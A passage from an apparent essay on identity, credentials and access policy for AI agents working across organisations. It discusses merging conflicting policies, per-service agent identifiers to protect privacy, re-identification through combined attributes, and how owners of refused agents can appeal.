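*Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration* (Cui, 2026), an individual draft that was due to expire in August 2026, proposes a more general procedure. Each organisation issues credentials to its own agents, and a gateway translates between the organisations' policies. If the policies conflict, the organisations share the relevant parts, identify the conflict, propose changes or exceptions, agree on a merged policy for that piece of work, and both enforce it.

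This is a sensible order of work, but the draft doesn't specify how to merge two policies. A compromise between 30 and 90 days, such as 60, would break the hospital's rule. For safety conditions, the merged policy should usually keep whichever side's requirement is stricter. The organisations also have to agree beforehand on what an agent's profile means. The draft's example profile gives the agent's accuracy as 0.92 and its data retention as "ephemeral", but neither is much use until both organisations know which test produced the score and how long "ephemeral" lasts.

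Translating between every pair of organisations quickly becomes impractical. Twenty organisations would need 380 one-way translations (20 × 19), compared with 40 if each translated to and from a shared vocabulary. But whoever controls that vocabulary gains some power over admission. An established company could push for a definition that its own agents meet and a rival's don't.

As with missing attributes, differences in definition are most dangerous when a rule prohibits the attribute. The broker might say that its agent, A, has no internet access because it has no web browser, even though A can send email. For prohibitions, the network should therefore use the broadest definition, which in this case counts any route to the outside as internet access.

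### When identifying an agent exposes a person

Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to connect a person's activities in different places. If someone's agent shows the same identifier to a cancer laboratory, an employer and a life insurer, any two of them can compare records. This can harm the person even if the identifier doesn't include their name.

Web Bot Auth is fairly private in this respect if an operator signs for all its users with the same key. The store then learns that the request came from an operator with perhaps a million customers. A separate public key for each person's agent would make it easier to assign responsibility but also much easier to track the person.

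One compromise is to give the agent a different identifier for each service. With a secret key k and a one-way function F, the agent's software could compute:

identifier = F(k, name of service)

The laboratory would see the same identifier on every visit, so it could recognise the agent or block it, while the insurer would see an unrelated identifier. If the issuer kept k, it could still trace the owner after a serious incident, but it could also follow everyone unless it split that power with another body. The services couldn't share a list of blocked agents without the issuer's help.

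Attributes can also identify someone. Suppose 1 in 50 agents has a certain certificate, 1 in 20 works in a certain region and 1 in 100 has a certain set of tools. If these are independent, only about 1 in 100,000 agents has all three, which might be a single agent in the whole network. It helps to prove attributes without revealing them, but knowing that an agent meets the conditions still narrows down which agent it could be. A service should therefore require only the attributes it needs to make its decision.

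### What an excluded owner needs

The case for an appeal is stronger when the owner has fewer alternatives. The broker can approach another hospital if one doesn't want to deal with A, but has no alternative if a registry refuses a certificate that every hospital demands. A very large store falls in between, because it has rivals but customers may specifically want to shop there.

The owner first needs to know which condition the agent failed, under which version of the rule and on whose evidence. An out-of-date list of tools might take minutes to correct, but only if the owner knows that it caused the refusal. Some of the designs described earlier make this difficult. When a match fails, matchmaking encryption is designed to reveal only that it failed. MAGIQ can refuse an agent simply because nobody has listed it, so the owner has no attribute to correct.

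Reasons for a refusal can also help an attacker, who could keep changing an agent's attributes until it got in. The enforcement point could therefore send a signed explanation to the verified owner instead of the agent, and limit how often the owner can try again. For the most sensitive conditions, it could encrypt the details so that only the people hearing the appeal can read them.

The people who decide appeals should not work for the issuer or compete with the owner. They also need the power to order a new test or have a wrongly refused credential issued, since advice alone would change little. Many agents exist for only a few minutes, so an appeal about one running copy would usually come too late. They should instead decide whether the owner's agents of that kind qualify. During an appeal, the network could allow limited contact. For example, a laboratory appealing the loss of its certificate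 might still receive test orders that contain sample numbers but no patient names.

Individual appeals won't reveal a general bias, so issuers and large platforms should also publish how often they refuse agents. If a store admitted 98% of its own agents and 60% of outside agents with the same credentials, the difference couldn't be due to the credentials.
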